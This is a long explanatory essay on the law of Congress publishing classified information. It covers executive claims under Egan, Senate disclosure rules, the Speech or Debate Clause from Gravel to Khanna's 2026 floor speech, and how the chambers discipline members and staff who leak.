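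Randolph Moss of the Office of Legal Counsel told the senators that the president had to control "how, when and under what circumstances" Congress received secrets. He imagined a foreign leader who tells the president something after being promised that it will never leave the room. If the interpreter could report it to Congress, the president would in effect have broken his word, and other leaders might stop confiding in him. Charles Robb, a Virginia Democrat, asked whether the president could withhold evidence of official wrongdoing when the wrongdoing was the only thing at stake. Moss answered that the president must ultimately decide.

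Neither Schroeder nor Moss discussed whether a chamber could publish secrets it already held. Government lawyers came closer to this question in 2014, when the ACLU was suing the CIA to obtain the Senate's torture report. In a declaration quoted by Just Security, the CIA's head of congressional affairs said the committee "would be required to submit its Report for a declassification review" before releasing it. The Justice Department called the review a "necessary precursor to public release". Marty Lederman, who had worked in the Office of Legal Counsel, could not see what the legal basis for this requirement might be.

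Neither filing mentioned Section 8 or a possible vote by the full Senate, according to Point of Order's *Does the Obama Administration Challenge the Senate's Authority to Release Classified Information*. The blog suggested that the officials might not have known about the procedure, or might have thought the committee had promised to submit to a review. The officials were trying to defeat a request for documents, so their two sentences are weak evidence of a considered position on Congress's powers.

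### What *Egan* decided

Thomas Egan was a laborer at a base in Washington State where the Navy serviced nuclear-armed submarines. The Navy denied him a security clearance because of his past drinking and his criminal record, which he had not fully disclosed. It then fired him because the job required a clearance. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints. The Supreme Court considered what it called the "narrow question" of whether the board had statutory authority to review the Navy's reasons for denying the clearance. It held, 5 to 3, that the board did not.

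The executive branch relies on one paragraph of Justice Harry Blackmun's majority opinion in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*. He wrote that the president's power to classify national security information and decide who sees it comes mainly from his role as commander in chief and "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant". Fisher's *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (2009) lists several letters in which officials cited the case to Congress, including a 2007 letter from Attorney General Michael Mukasey to the Speaker of the House.

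Louis Fisher, who had also testified in 1998, answers that the case was about the meaning of a statute. The Justice Department had said so in its brief, and neither side's lawyer had any reason to defend the powers of Congress. Egan's lawyer complained to the justices that the government had hidden the statute behind a "cloud called national security". Fisher adds that a president who has a power without a grant from Congress may still have to obey a law that limits it.

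Fisher is right about the holding, but he is a little too dismissive of the paragraph. Blackmun used the president's constitutional authority as a reason to read the board's powers narrowly, so it was part of the reasoning behind the decision. Fisher also relies heavily on the phrase "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", which comes from a sentence about when courts should hesitate to interfere in military affairs. That sentence does not directly address how far Congress may limit the president.

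Even so, *Egan* was a dispute between the Navy and another executive body over one man's job. The justices did not have to decide whether the president's authority was exclusive, and nobody asked them whether it extended to documents held by a Senate committee. The Office of Legal Counsel has since conceded some authority to Congress. In a 2011 opinion, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *OLC Opinion Notes Role for Congress in Classification*, its acting head, Caroline Krass, quoted Blackmun's words but denied that Congress "entirely lacks authority to legislate" on the disclosure of classified information.

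### From withholding secrets to forbidding publication

The executive branch's argument is weakest where it moves from controlling access to forbidding publication, because a power to withhold a document is of little use once the president has handed it over. Moss's main historical examples concerned information that the executive branch still held. In 1792, Washington's cabinet advised that he could refuse to give papers to the House. William Rehnquist, as a Justice Department lawyer, concluded that the president could "withhold from Congress" information about foreign relations or national security.

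Moss also quoted Justice Potter Stewart's opinion in the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, which described the executive's "largely unshared duty" to preserve its internal security. Stewart voted in that case to let two newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. He thought the president was responsible for keeping secrets within the executive branch, but he did not think this entitled the president to stop the newspapers.

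The government's complaint about Section 306 also applies poorly to Section 8. Moss objected that a single employee could bypass the president and his advisers, when the two branches ought to work out their differences. Under Section 8, the president receives notice and has five days to object, and the full Senate decides if the dispute goes further. The president still lacks the final say that Moss thought he needed.

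But the arguments that Congress's defenders made in 1998 do not easily extend to publication either. Peter Raven-Hansen, a law professor, said that when the Constitution does not expressly give a power to one branch, courts balance the two branches' interests. They ask how far Congress has hindered the president's work and whether it had an overriding need to do so. He thought Section 306 passed this test partly because the information would go to committees with rules to protect it. Richard Shelby, the Alabama Republican who chaired the committee, also stressed that it could act on secrets without making them public.

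A chamber that publishes classified information gives up that safeguard, so it would need a stronger justification. Raven-Hansen's testimony suggests that a chamber might have one if it held evidence that officials had lied to Congress or broken the law. He could not imagine a weightier interest for Congress than obtaining evidence of such lies. A chamber would have a much weaker case for publishing a secret merely because it was interesting.

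The executive branch has a better argument when a committee accepts documents on agreed terms. A president who may refuse to hand over a document can perhaps lend it on condition that nobody publishes it, as Ford's officials did with the Pike Committee. Lederman considered whether senators might have signed nondisclosure agreements for the torture investigation. He would have been very surprised if Feinstein had signed one, and it was unclear to him how anyone would enforce it against a senator. Feinstein had claimed, in writing, control of the committee's reports. A committee that had instead agreed to leave control with the executive branch would break its promise by publishing, whether or not a court would enforce the agreement.

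### What each house can claim for itself

Congress's case starts with Article I, section 5, which lets each house make its own rules and decide which parts of its journal to keep secret. Raven-Hansen pointed out that this is the Constitution's only express provision for keeping government information secret, and that it gives the choice to Congress. Moss conceded that no provision gives the president exclusive authority over national security information.

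The journal provision does not cover everything in a committee's files, since a CIA cable is not a proceeding of the Senate. But if a senator reads the cable aloud in a closed session, her speech is part of the proceedings. The Senate can reasonably claim the right to decide whether that speech should stay secret, and the provision gives the president no role in that decision.

In *United States v. Ballin* (1892), the Supreme Court said that a house of Congress may not use its rules to ignore constitutional restraints. So if the Constitution gave the president exclusive control of secrets, Section 8 could not take it away. Congress therefore has to rebut the claim of exclusive control before it can rely on its rule-making power, and it is helped by the weak support that *Egan* gives that claim.

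Congress can also argue that a classification order is an instruction to the president's subordinates. Fisher told the committee in 1998 that a president issues such orders to guide the executive branch and cannot use them to restrict the powers of Congress. This seems right, because otherwise a president could reduce legislators' constitutional powers by classifying a document.

Lederman knew of no criminal law that forbids everyone, senators included, to publish classified information of the kind in the torture report. Narrower laws protect codes, covert agents' identities and some information about national defense. Congress has repeatedly protected its own access in such laws. A 1951 statute on classified information lets officials give it to committees that lawfully demand it, and a 1994 statute against removing classified documents exempts those provided to Congress. But these exemptions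 concern giving information to Congress and don't settle whether Congress may then publish it.

Congress's case also has a gap. Fisher relied on Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in a 1952 case about President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Jackson thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorized his action, uncertain when Congress was silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when he defied Congress. Fisher was defending a proposed statute, but Section 8 and clause 11(g) are each a rule of only one house, so a president who resisted them would not clearly be defying an act of Congress.

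The closest statute is section 3091(d) of Title 50, which requires each house to write procedures against "unauthorized" disclosure. Congress enacted it after both houses had adopted their disclosure rules, which suggests but does not prove that it regarded publication under those rules as authorized. Congress could strengthen its position by writing the power to publish into a statute, though it would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

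### Did presidents accept the 1976 rules?

Lawyers often treat long practice as evidence of what the Constitution allows. According to Point of Order, no administration before 2014 is known to have questioned either chamber's power to release classified information. In the 1976 debate, the only constitutional objection to Section 8 came from James Abourezk, a South Dakota Democrat who thought it deferred too much to the executive branch. George H. W. Bush, then the director of central intelligence, raised the milder concern that Section 8 might conflict with his statutory duty to protect intelligence sources and methods.

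In 1978 President Jimmy Carter ordered the agencies to keep the two committees "fully and currently informed", although the executive branch could have refused to share sensitive intelligence until both houses changed their rules. Point of Order suggests that officials preferred Section 8 to the earlier practice, which let individual committees decide on their own to publish.

This silence is weak evidence of agreement, because a president has little reason to fight a power that nobody uses. But presidents sometimes object in advance. Moss told the senators that President Bush had expressly reserved a constitutional right to share less about covert actions than the National Security Act required. The nearest equivalent for the disclosure rules is Donald McGahn's 2018 letter about the Nunes memo, which raised constitutional concerns but did not directly challenge the rules.

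Presidents have therefore not agreed that Congress has the final word. But for almost fifty years they have shared secrets with committees whose published rules provide for disclosure over the president's objection, so it is hard to claim that Congress always makes an unspoken promise never to publish the classified documents it accepts.

### Does it matter if the secret is Restricted Data?

The executive branch has a stronger case for forbidding the publication of nuclear weapons information, because the Atomic Energy Act makes it secret by law. In Jackson's terms, a president who enforced the act would be acting with Congress's authorization. The act makes it a crime for anyone, even someone who holds the information lawfully, to disclose it with reason to believe that this will injure the United States or help a foreign country. In 1979 a federal judge used the act to stop a magazine,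 The Progressive, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after other people published similar material.

One house cannot repeal a statute, but it could argue that Congress never meant the act to govern what a chamber publishes, and that an ordinary statute cannot remove a power that the Constitution gives to each house. It could also point out that Section 8 covers "any information" in the committee's possession, with no exception for nuclear secrets. These are respectable arguments, but a chamber would find it harder to justify ignoring a law that Congress had passed than ignoring a president's order.

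### Is a vote to publish a legislative veto?

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, a device that let Congress cancel executive decisions without passing a law. A statute had allowed either house to overturn an attorney general's decision to let a deportable immigrant stay, and the House had used it against Jagdish Chadha. The Court held that Congress can change the legal rights and duties of people outside Congress only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the president. A Section 8 vote looks similar because one house overrides a president's decision.

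The resemblance is probably superficial. After the vote, the information is still classified, officials must still protect it, and no agency has to release anything. The Senate has decided only what its committee will publish, a decision either house makes whenever it releases a report or hearing transcript. The Court in *Chadha* also accepted that each house may act alone on certain internal matters, including its rules.

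A president could reply that publication does more damage than many legislative vetoes because it is irreversible. That is a serious reason for a chamber to be careful, but *Chadha* was about legal effects, and an act can have serious practical effects without being legislation, as when a hearing ends an official's career.

The objection would be much stronger if a house claimed that its vote had *declassified* the information, so that officials were free to discuss it, because one house would then be changing the legal duties of people in another branch. Taken literally, Feinstein's 2014 announcement that her committee had voted to "declassify" its report described that sort of veto.

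### Why no court has decided, and whether one could

Neither chamber has ever voted under its rule to overrule a president, so no judge has had to decide whether a chamber can. If a chamber did, the Speech or Debate Clause would make it very hard for the government to sue or prosecute the members who had voted. Judges have avoided ruling on related disputes that did reach them.

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan ordered employees with access to secrets to sign nondisclosure agreements, and Congress later barred the use of funds to carry out the policy. Judge Oliver Gasch ruled in 1988 that Congress had unconstitutionally interfered with the president's control of national security information. The Supreme Court threw out his decision the next year, in *American Foreign Service Association v. Garfinkel*. It told him not to rule on the relative authority of the two branches unless he found it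 "imperative to do so", and he then dismissed the case without deciding the constitutional question.

An appeals court was just as cautious in the 1970s, when the Justice Department sued AT&T to stop it from giving a House subcommittee records of wiretaps. The judges pressed the two sides to negotiate. At the 1998 hearing, Bob Kerrey, a Nebraska Democrat, asked how the Supreme Court would rule if Congress passed Section 306 over a veto and the president sued. Fisher expected the Court to uphold the law, while Moss thought it would either side with the president or avoid the question. Given *Garfinkel* and the AT&T case, the Court seems most likely to avoid the question.

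A court could still address the issue in a case against someone who is not a member of Congress. In *Doe v. McMillan* (1973), the Supreme Court held that officials who print and distribute congressional documents to the public do not always share the members' immunity. The government might therefore try to stop a printer or a private website from releasing a report. It would have to act before the report came out, and it would probably face the demanding standard it failed to meet in the Pentagon Papers case. A committee could make such a suit harder by posting the report on its own website.

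The question might also come up after publication. If the president stopped sending documents to a committee that had published classified information, the committee could subpoena them and go to court. He might then defend his refusal by arguing that the publication was unlawful, and a judge would have to rule on that argument or, as in the AT&T case, send the two sides back to negotiate.

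## Is a member of Congress who reveals a secret alone protected from prosecution?

The government cannot prosecute a member of Congress for revealing a secret in a floor speech or at a committee hearing. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects her even if she ignored Section 8 or clause 11(g), and even if the president was right that publication would do harm. But the Clause covers only legislative work, so if she gives the same secret to a reporter or posts it online, she probably has no more immunity than any other citizen.

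### What counts as a legislative act

Under Article I, section 6, members of Congress "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for "any Speech or Debate in either House". Other places include courtrooms and grand juries, the panels of citizens that decide whether to bring federal charges. A member's own chamber is not another place, so it can still censure or expel her. The same section protects members from arrest while Congress is in session, but courts have read its exceptions to cover all crimes, so this protection would not help a member accused of disclosing secrets.

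The wording of the Speech or Debate Clause goes back to the English Bill of Rights of 1689, which followed a long struggle with monarchs who used the courts to intimidate legislators. Because the clause is meant to keep the executive from controlling legislators, American judges have extended its protection from speeches to votes, committee reports and conduct at hearings.

In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court set the test for whether the Speech or Debate Clause protects acts other than speech and debate. The act must be "an integral part of the deliberative and communicative processes" by which members take part in committee or floor proceedings. Those proceedings must concern legislation or another matter that the Constitution assigns to either house. An act is not legislative just because senators often do it as part of their job. For example, the Clause does not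 protect a member's efforts to persuade an agency to change a decision.

### Gravel's night session

In June 1971 Daniel Ellsberg, a defense analyst who had copied the Pentagon Papers, was looking for a senator to put them on the public record. He chose Mike Gravel, a first-term Democrat from Alaska who was trying to block an extension of the military draft with a filibuster. According to Columbia Magazine's *The Lonely Senator* (2021), a Washington Post editor handed Gravel a copy outside a hotel just before midnight on June 24, while a court order barred the New York Times from printing more of the study. Gravel's staff read the papers over the weekend and told him about each name they found so he could decide whether to cut it.

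Gravel planned to read the papers aloud in the Senate on June 29. He told Democracy Now! (2014) that he mistakenly began by asking for a quorum call, a count of the senators present, so that Senate employees could warn their families of a long night. Too few senators came, and he needed unanimous consent to continue without them. Robert Griffin, the Michigan Republican who would challenge the Church Committee four years later, objected.

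Gravel also chaired the Subcommittee on Buildings and Grounds, so he called a hearing that night and had notices pushed under the other members' doors. Representative John Dow of New York testified that he wanted a federal building in his district. Gravel replied that the war had used up the money, and began reading the papers to explain how the country had got into it. He read until about 1 a.m., weeping at times, according to The Nation's *Mike Gravel Told Americans What Was Being Done in Their Name*. He then asked for unanimous consent to put the rest in the subcommittee's record, and nobody objected. His office copied the papers for reporters.

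A federal grand jury investigating the release of the papers subpoenaed Leonard Rodberg, who had joined Gravel's staff on the day of the hearing and helped with it. It also subpoenaed the director of M.I.T. Press, whom Gravel's staff had reportedly approached about publishing the papers. Gravel went to court to block the questioning. The Justice Department argued that the hearing had been "special, unauthorized, and untimely", but the trial judge refused to examine whether a history of the Vietnam War was a proper subject for a subcommittee on buildings.

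The Senate supported Gravel's legal position. In a resolution of March 23, 1972, reprinted in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Deschler's Precedents*, it agreed to file a brief and pay some of his costs but expressed no judgment on what he had done.

### What the Court decided

On June 29, 1972, exactly a year after the hearing, the Court called Gravel's claim to immunity for what happened there "incontrovertible". The government had apparently stopped disputing it by then. The Court also held that an aide shares the member's protection for anything that would be a legislative act if the member did it, so the grand jury could not question Rodberg about his help with the hearing.

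Gravel had also given the papers to Beacon Press, a publisher owned by the Unitarian Universalist Association, which published them as a book. Five justices held, however, that this publication was "in no way essential to the deliberations of the Senate". The Clause therefore did not excuse republishing the papers if doing so was a crime, and the grand jury could ask Rodberg about the arrangement.

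The grand jury could also ask Rodberg how the papers reached Gravel, as long as the questions did not touch on legislative acts. An official who secretly gives a senator documents to read aloud therefore takes a much greater risk than the senator. Investigators may also look for the source in the member's own files. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the Speech or Debate Clause* (2017), two federal appeals courts have held that in criminal cases the Clause stops prosecutors from using privileged documents as evidence but does not stop investigators from reading them.

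The Court added that neither a senator nor an aide may break a valid criminal law while preparing for a legislative act. Gravel accepted that the government could have prosecuted him if he had stolen the papers himself. A member who learns a secret in an authorized briefing and describes it from memory avoids this problem, but one who carries classified documents out of a secure room to read them on the floor might not.

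*Gravel* left two questions open. The Court did not decide what would happen if a whole chamber, rather than one senator, ordered publication, which gives a vote under Section 8 or clause 11(g) a legal advantage over acting alone. The Court also noted that an 1881 decision had left open the possibility of holding members responsible for acts "of an extraordinary character" in a chamber. A prosecutor might try that argument against a member who read out instructions for building a weapon, for example, but *Gravel* gives it little support.

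### Why telling the public is not a legislative act

In *United States v. Brewster*, decided in the same term, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the prosecution of a former senator for bribery because the government could prove its case without examining his legislative acts. Chief Justice Warren Burger also listed things members do for political rather than legislative reasons, including sending newsletters, issuing news releases and giving speeches outside Congress. In a later bribery case, *United States v. Helstoski*, the Court barred prosecutors from introducing a legislative act as evidence. So if a member revealed a secret in a floor speech and then repeated it on television, prosecutors could not use the floor speech to prove what she knew.

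*Doe v. McMillan* (1973) concerned a House committee's report on the public schools in Washington, D.C. People named in the report sued, saying it defamed them. The Court held that the committee's members and staff were immune for preparing the report, and that the members were also immune for voting to publish it. But it held that people who distributed the report more widely than Congress's work required might not be immune.

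The clearest limit comes from *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979). Senator William Proxmire had mocked federal agencies for spending almost half a million dollars on Ronald Hutchinson's research into aggression. He used nearly the same text in a Senate speech and in a press release for 275 members of the news media. Hutchinson sued for defamation. The Supreme Court held that the Speech or Debate Clause did not protect the press release or Proxmire's newsletters, and said in a footnote that it did not protect defamatory remarks in television and radio interviews either. The Court wrote that informing the public might be valuable but was not part of legislating.

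Senator Sam Ervin, who had argued for the Senate in *Gravel*, thought decisions of this kind showed a "shocking lack of understanding" of what representatives do. His complaint has some force, since a member may reveal a secret to an almost empty chamber but not in a letter to the people who elected her. But if the privilege covered everything members told voters, members could ignore libel and secrecy laws whenever they published anything.

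Hutchinson's case was about libel, which can hurt its victim again when repeated. Repeating a secret already revealed on the floor usually does little new damage, so prosecutors would have less reason to pursue a press release that followed a speech than one that came first. This protection is only practical, and it did not stop the grand jury in *Gravel* from investigating the republication of papers that were already in a subcommittee's public record.

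### The test applied to eight ways of revealing a secret

No criminal law bans publishing every kind of classified information, so prosecutors would need a narrower one. The main danger is section 793 of the federal criminal code, part of the Espionage Act, which covers passing national defense information to people not entitled to it. Section 798 covers codes and intercepted communications.

The grand jury in *Gravel* was also considering sections 641 (keeping government property), 2071 (removing or concealing public records) and 371 (conspiracy). The last column of the table lists the charges that would best fit each act if a court found no immunity.

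| Act | Immunity | Reason | Possible charge without immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor speech | Settled | This is the core of the Clause | 793, or 798 for intercepted communications |
| Speaking at a committee hearing | Settled | *Gravel* | Same |
| Placing a document in the record | Settled for a committee's record, likely for the Congressional Record | In *Proxmire* the Court assumed, without deciding, that printed but undelivered speeches are immune | 793; 641 or 2071 for how the member obtained it |
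| Press release | Doubtful | *Proxmire* denied it in a libel case | 793 or 798 |
| Television interview | Doubtful | Same | 793 or 798 |
| Social media post | Doubtful | It closely resembles a newsletter | 793 or 798 |
| Private talk with a reporter | Doubtful | It is not part of any proceeding | 793 or 798 |
| Aide's help | Settled for a speech or hearing, doubtful for outside publication | *Gravel* | 793; 371 for planning it with others |

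Calling immunity "doubtful" for the four acts outside Congress overstates the member's chances. The Supreme Court's decisions all point against it, although it is uncertain whether a court would make an exception for a disclosure of great public importance. Without immunity, she could still raise the ordinary defenses, such as arguing that the information did not concern national defense.

### Getting the secret into the record

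A member can say anything in a closed committee hearing without fear of prosecution, but the public won't hear it. If she speaks publicly and wasn't allowed to take notes on the classified documents, she will have to describe them from memory and ask people to trust her.

A public hearing needs a cooperative chair. Gravel chaired his own subcommittee, but members of the minority party normally don't chair committees or subcommittees. The Intercept reported in 2014 that Senate chairs had to give a week's notice of a hearing unless the committee or subcommittee found good cause to hold it sooner.

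A senator who opposes a disclosure on the Senate floor can object, as Griffin did in 1971, or force a closed session with the support of one other senator. House members usually speak under strict time limits, which hinder reading a long document more than giving a short warning.

Putting a document into the record without reading it requires unanimous consent. Members normally give consent as a formality, but if one objects, the member speaking must read every page. A chamber can also order words struck from its printed record. That would do little to restore secrecy after a live broadcast, though it could leave later readers without an official text.

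A member can avoid most of these obstacles if she only wants to reveal that a program exists and explain why it worries her, because that takes just a minute or two. They are much harder to avoid if the public needs to see the evidence.

### The appeals to Mark Udall

After Udall lost his seat in November 2014, The Nation's *Before Senator Mark Udall Leaves Office, He Can Make History* promoted the campaign for him to read the torture report into the record, and Gravel offered to fly to Washington to help. Udall told the Denver Post that he would "keep all options on the table", according to Mediaite's *Dem Sen. Udall Considers Reading CIA Torture Report on Senate Floor*.

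Reading the report on the floor would have given him settled immunity, but the report was long. At two minutes a page, he would have needed about 17 hours for the 500-page summary and more than nine days without a break for all 6,700 pages. He could have read only the redacted passages or the most important findings in far less time.

The Intercept suggested that Udall copy Gravel's method, since Udall chaired the Armed Services Committee's Subcommittee on Strategic Forces. If nobody had objected, he could have put the whole report into the subcommittee's record at once. The CIA's prisons had little to do with nuclear forces, but Gravel's subcommittee had an even weaker connection to Vietnam, and the judge had refused to consider that issue. It was less clear whether Udall could call a hearing on his own. The committee's rules required the "specified authorization" of the committee or subcommittee,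 and its lawyers would not tell The Intercept whether the chair's approval was enough.

Gravel told Democracy Now! that Udall had a simpler option. Because the report was already in the Intelligence Committee's records, he said, Udall could hand out copies in the Capitol press room with "no risk". This was bad legal advice, because the Court had protected Gravel for what he did at the hearing, not for every later step to get the papers to the public. Udall would have been giving a secret report to reporters outside any proceeding, which looks more like Proxmire's press release than a speech.

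Udall did use the floor, but he released much less than the campaigners wanted. On December 10, the day after the committee published its summary, he spoke for nearly 50 minutes, accusing the CIA of lying and calling on its director, John Brennan, to resign (Roll Call's *Udall* (2015)). He also disclosed parts of the Panetta Review, an internal CIA study of the interrogation program, according to The Nation's *Senator Udall Discloses CIA Findings on Torture and Blasts Obama's Inaction*. He did not read out the committee's full report. In late December, an open appeal published by Common Dreams (2014) complained of a "white flag" beneath his rhetoric.

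Fear of prosecution is a poor explanation for Udall's restraint, because the law clearly protected floor speeches. Techdirt's *Mark Udall's Open To Releasing CIA Torture Report Himself* (2014) noted that a senator who revealed secrets might lose a seat on the Intelligence Committee, and Gravel blamed pressure from colleagues. Neither should have mattered much to a senator who was leaving. Udall's comments in June 2013 may be a better clue. Frustrated by secret surveillance programs, he said he had done everything "short of leaking classified information" and was not going to do that. The publication of the summary had also given him much of what he wanted.

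Ron Wyden told Rolling Stone that he thought "all the time" about reading secrets on the Senate floor, but that a senator who wants to be a watchdog tries to work within the rules. The law professor Josh Chafetz wrote that if Wyden and Udall had not even tried the Senate's disclosure procedure, they owed the public an explanation. This seems fair, because the rules that limited the two senators also entitled either of them to a committee vote.

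### Floor immunity in 2025 and 2026

Members have recently used the floor to name people they accuse of crimes or people whose names the government has withheld. In a 2025 House speech, Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, accused four men of sexual assault. One of the men sued her, and a federal judge dismissed the case, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia.

On February 10, 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, read aloud on the House floor six men's names that the Justice Department had redacted from government files about Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who died in custody in 2019 while awaiting trial on sex trafficking charges. A 2025 law required the department to publish the files with only limited redactions. The day before Khanna read the names, he and Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, spent two hours with less redacted copies at a department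 office and concluded that the department had wrongly hidden them (NextShark's *Ro Khanna reads 6 redacted Epstein file names into congressional record*).

Massie had wanted the department to correct the redactions itself so that members would not have to disclose names, according to Inquisitr's *Six Alleged Epstein Co-Conspirators Named in Congressional Showdown* (2026). Khanna had warned that appearing in the files did not make someone guilty, but he introduced the six as "wealthy, powerful men" whom the government was hiding. Law professor Jonathan Turley, quoted in Instapundit's *JONATHAN TURLEY ON RO KHANNA’S ABUSE OF POWER*, wrote that four of them had no connection to Epstein and had only stood in a police lineup.

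The Clause mainly protected Khanna from lawsuits by the men he named in his speech. The speech did not test the law on classified information, because the names were not military or intelligence secrets. Turley also wrote that the department had removed the redactions at Khanna's request before he spoke.

His mistake still matters for anyone thinking of revealing a classified program alone. He had seen the files for two hours, and no procedure required him to check his reading with anyone who knew why the names were there. A member who describes a secret program after one restricted briefing could make the same kind of mistake, and officials might be unable to correct her without revealing more. The people she harmed could not sue her for what she said on the floor. Turley therefore wanted Congress to have its own remedies for members who abuse the privilege.

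## How does Congress punish members and staff who reveal secrets?

Congress already has the remedies that Turley wanted, but it rarely uses them against members. The Speech or Debate Clause protects a member only from questioning outside Congress, so her own chamber may punish her even for a floor speech. In 1811 the Senate censured, or formally condemned, Timothy Pickering of Massachusetts for reading diplomatic papers aloud in open session before the Senate had lifted their secrecy. In 1844 it censured Benjamin Tappan of Ohio for giving a newspaper the secret treaty to annex Texas. Neither chamber seems to have censured or expelled a member for revealing a secret since then.

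### The penalties for members

Senators take no secrecy oath, but Rule XXIX, paragraph 5, of the *Standing Rules of the Senate* makes them liable to expulsion, the chamber's heaviest penalty, if they disclose the "secret or confidential business or proceedings" of the Senate or its committees. The paragraph has no exception for evidence of wrongdoing. Expulsion requires a two-thirds vote, so censure, which needs only a simple majority, is a more realistic threat.

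Senate Resolution 400 makes the Select Committee on Ethics responsible for investigating leaks of intelligence information. If the committee finds a "significant breach of confidentiality", it must report to the Senate and recommend a penalty such as censure, removal from a committee or expulsion. The Ethics Committee has equal numbers from each party, so neither party can punish an opponent without the other's help.

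The Ethics Committee must investigate only breaches of Section 8's restriction on information about *lawful* intelligence activities, so this duty may not extend to a senator who exposes an illegal program. The committee could still open an inquiry under its general authority over improper conduct. Under the rules of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, any unauthorized disclosure of that committee's information is grounds for a referral, although the chairman and vice chairman must notify the party leaders first. A senator who exposed a crime could therefore cite the word "lawful" to argue for leniency, but could not rely on it to avoid punishment.

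The House relies more on oaths. It adopted its general secrecy oath in 1995, after a 1993 attempt to impose one on both chambers failed. Members of the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence swear a second oath, in which they also promise not to "cause to be disclosed" any classified information they receive there. Under the committee's rules, the duty of secrecy continues after a member leaves and also covers unclassified matters, including the questions colleagues ask in closed meetings.

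The House Ethics Committee can investigate leaks of intelligence information and must report any allegation it finds substantiated. According to the Congressional Research Service, punishments for revealing what happened in a closed session of either chamber can range from loss of seniority or a fine to expulsion.

Party leaders can also take away a committee seat without an ethics inquiry. The Speaker appoints the members of the House Intelligence Committee, and in early 2023 Adam Schiff and Eric Swalwell lost their places on it, according to the media company CAFE. Neither removal followed a finding that the member had leaked a secret. Removal is much quicker than an ethics case, but a Speaker can use it just as easily against a political opponent.

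### The penalties for staff

Staff can lose their jobs without a vote of either chamber. In the House, the employing member or committee chair typically imposes penalties for security violations, which range from a written reprimand to loss of clearance and dismissal. The Senate's security office can refer an intentional violation to the Ethics Committee, the Justice Department or both, according to the Congressional Research Service.

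Aides to the Senate Intelligence Committee have especially strict duties. They must agree under oath to follow its security rules, and they may not discuss even its procedures with outsiders, during or after their employment, unless the committee permits it. If an aide breaks any of its rules, the committee must immediately consider discipline. A 2010 edition of the Congressional Research Service's report on the subject lists proposals for still more control over staff, such as requiring polygraph or drug tests before they could see classified information.

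### Michael Harrington and Chile

In April 1974 CIA Director William Colby secretly told a House Armed Services subcommittee about the agency's work against Salvador Allende, the elected Chilean president whom the army had overthrown the previous September. Michael Harrington, a Massachusetts Democrat, had asked for the briefing but did not sit on the subcommittee. Before he could read the transcript, he had to sign a pledge not to reveal classified information to any unauthorized person.

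Harrington learned that a White House committee had authorized about $11 million between 1962 and 1973 to keep Allende from winning and then to "destabilize" his government. Officials had repeatedly denied interfering. In an article reprinted in the Congressional Record's *Michael J. Harrington* (1975), he recalled that when he asked the subcommittee's chairman, Lucien Nedzi of Michigan, what he planned to do, Nedzi "replied with a philosophical shrug".

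Several other members were sympathetic but did nothing. On July 18 Harrington wrote to the chairmen of the House and Senate committees on foreign affairs, summarizing Colby's testimony and asking for a public investigation. In it, he called the existing oversight system "illusory". The New York Times published the main facts on September 8, after its reporter Seymour Hersh obtained a copy of the letter.

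Harrington denied that he or his office had given Hersh the letter. But the subcommittee read his pledge as covering disclosure to other members of Congress, so it considered his letter to two committee chairmen a breach in itself. He had also consulted a friend at the Washington Post, on the understanding that the friend would not publish the story, which is harder to defend than telling the chairmen.

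The subcommittee questioned Harrington in a closed session that September, and one member compared him to Benedict Arnold, the American general who defected to the British. The subcommittee was considering disciplinary action, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Congressman Faces Disciplinary Action* (1974), but nothing happened for almost nine months.

In June 1975 the Times reported that Nedzi, who was leading the House's new intelligence inquiry, had known about CIA assassination plots for more than a year without acting. Five days later, on June 10, the full Armed Services Committee voted to bar Harrington from its files. Harrington said the committee had met without a quorum and without telling him. It later confirmed the ban by a narrow majority. The House, meanwhile, voted 290 to 64 against accepting Nedzi's resignation from the inquiry.

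Harrington thought the committee was trying to divert attention from Nedzi. His account is not neutral, but the timing supports it. He also quoted the columnist Jack Anderson, who said he had "no difficulty getting secrets out of that committee". If Anderson was telling the truth, the committee tolerated some leaks and punished Harrington for an inconvenient one.

Representative Robin Beard, a Tennessee Republican, filed a complaint against Harrington. The House ethics committee dropped it in late 1975 on the ground that the subcommittee had not properly closed the session at which Colby testified. The ethics committee therefore never decided whether a member may break a secrecy pledge to expose official lies. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Oversight of U.S. Government Intelligence Functions* (1976) includes documents about the complaint. CAFE overlooks it when it claims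 that neither Harrington nor Nedzi ever faced a formal investigation.

When the House replaced Nedzi's committee with Otis Pike's in July 1975, it left off both Harrington, who had spoken out, and Nedzi, who had kept quiet.

### The search for the Pike leaker

The House tried much harder to find out who had leaked the Pike Committee's report. In February 1976 it ordered its ethics committee to investigate. Investigators questioned hundreds of people, and members of the Pike Committee had to testify. Daniel Schorr, the reporter who had passed the report to the Village Voice, refused to name his source.

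The ethics committee narrowly decided against seeking contempt charges and never identified the leaker. CBS had taken Schorr off the air, and he resigned that September. The main penalty therefore fell on a journalist, although he had never promised the House to keep its secrets and the leaker probably had.

### Leahy and Torricelli

Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, was vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee when it drafted a report on the Iran-Contra affair. Reagan administration officials had secretly sold weapons to Iran and diverted some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. In January 1987 the committee voted against releasing the draft, but NBC News soon reported on its contents. Leahy left the committee that month. In July he admitted that he had let a reporter look at the draft.

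The draft was unclassified, so Leahy had broken the committee's confidence but had not revealed classified information. He said he had wanted to show that the committee was withholding the draft because it was incomplete, not because it wanted to embarrass the president. He could have defended his colleagues this way without showing anyone the text. Leahy gave up his seat on the committee, but the Senate did not censure him, and he later chaired its Judiciary Committee.

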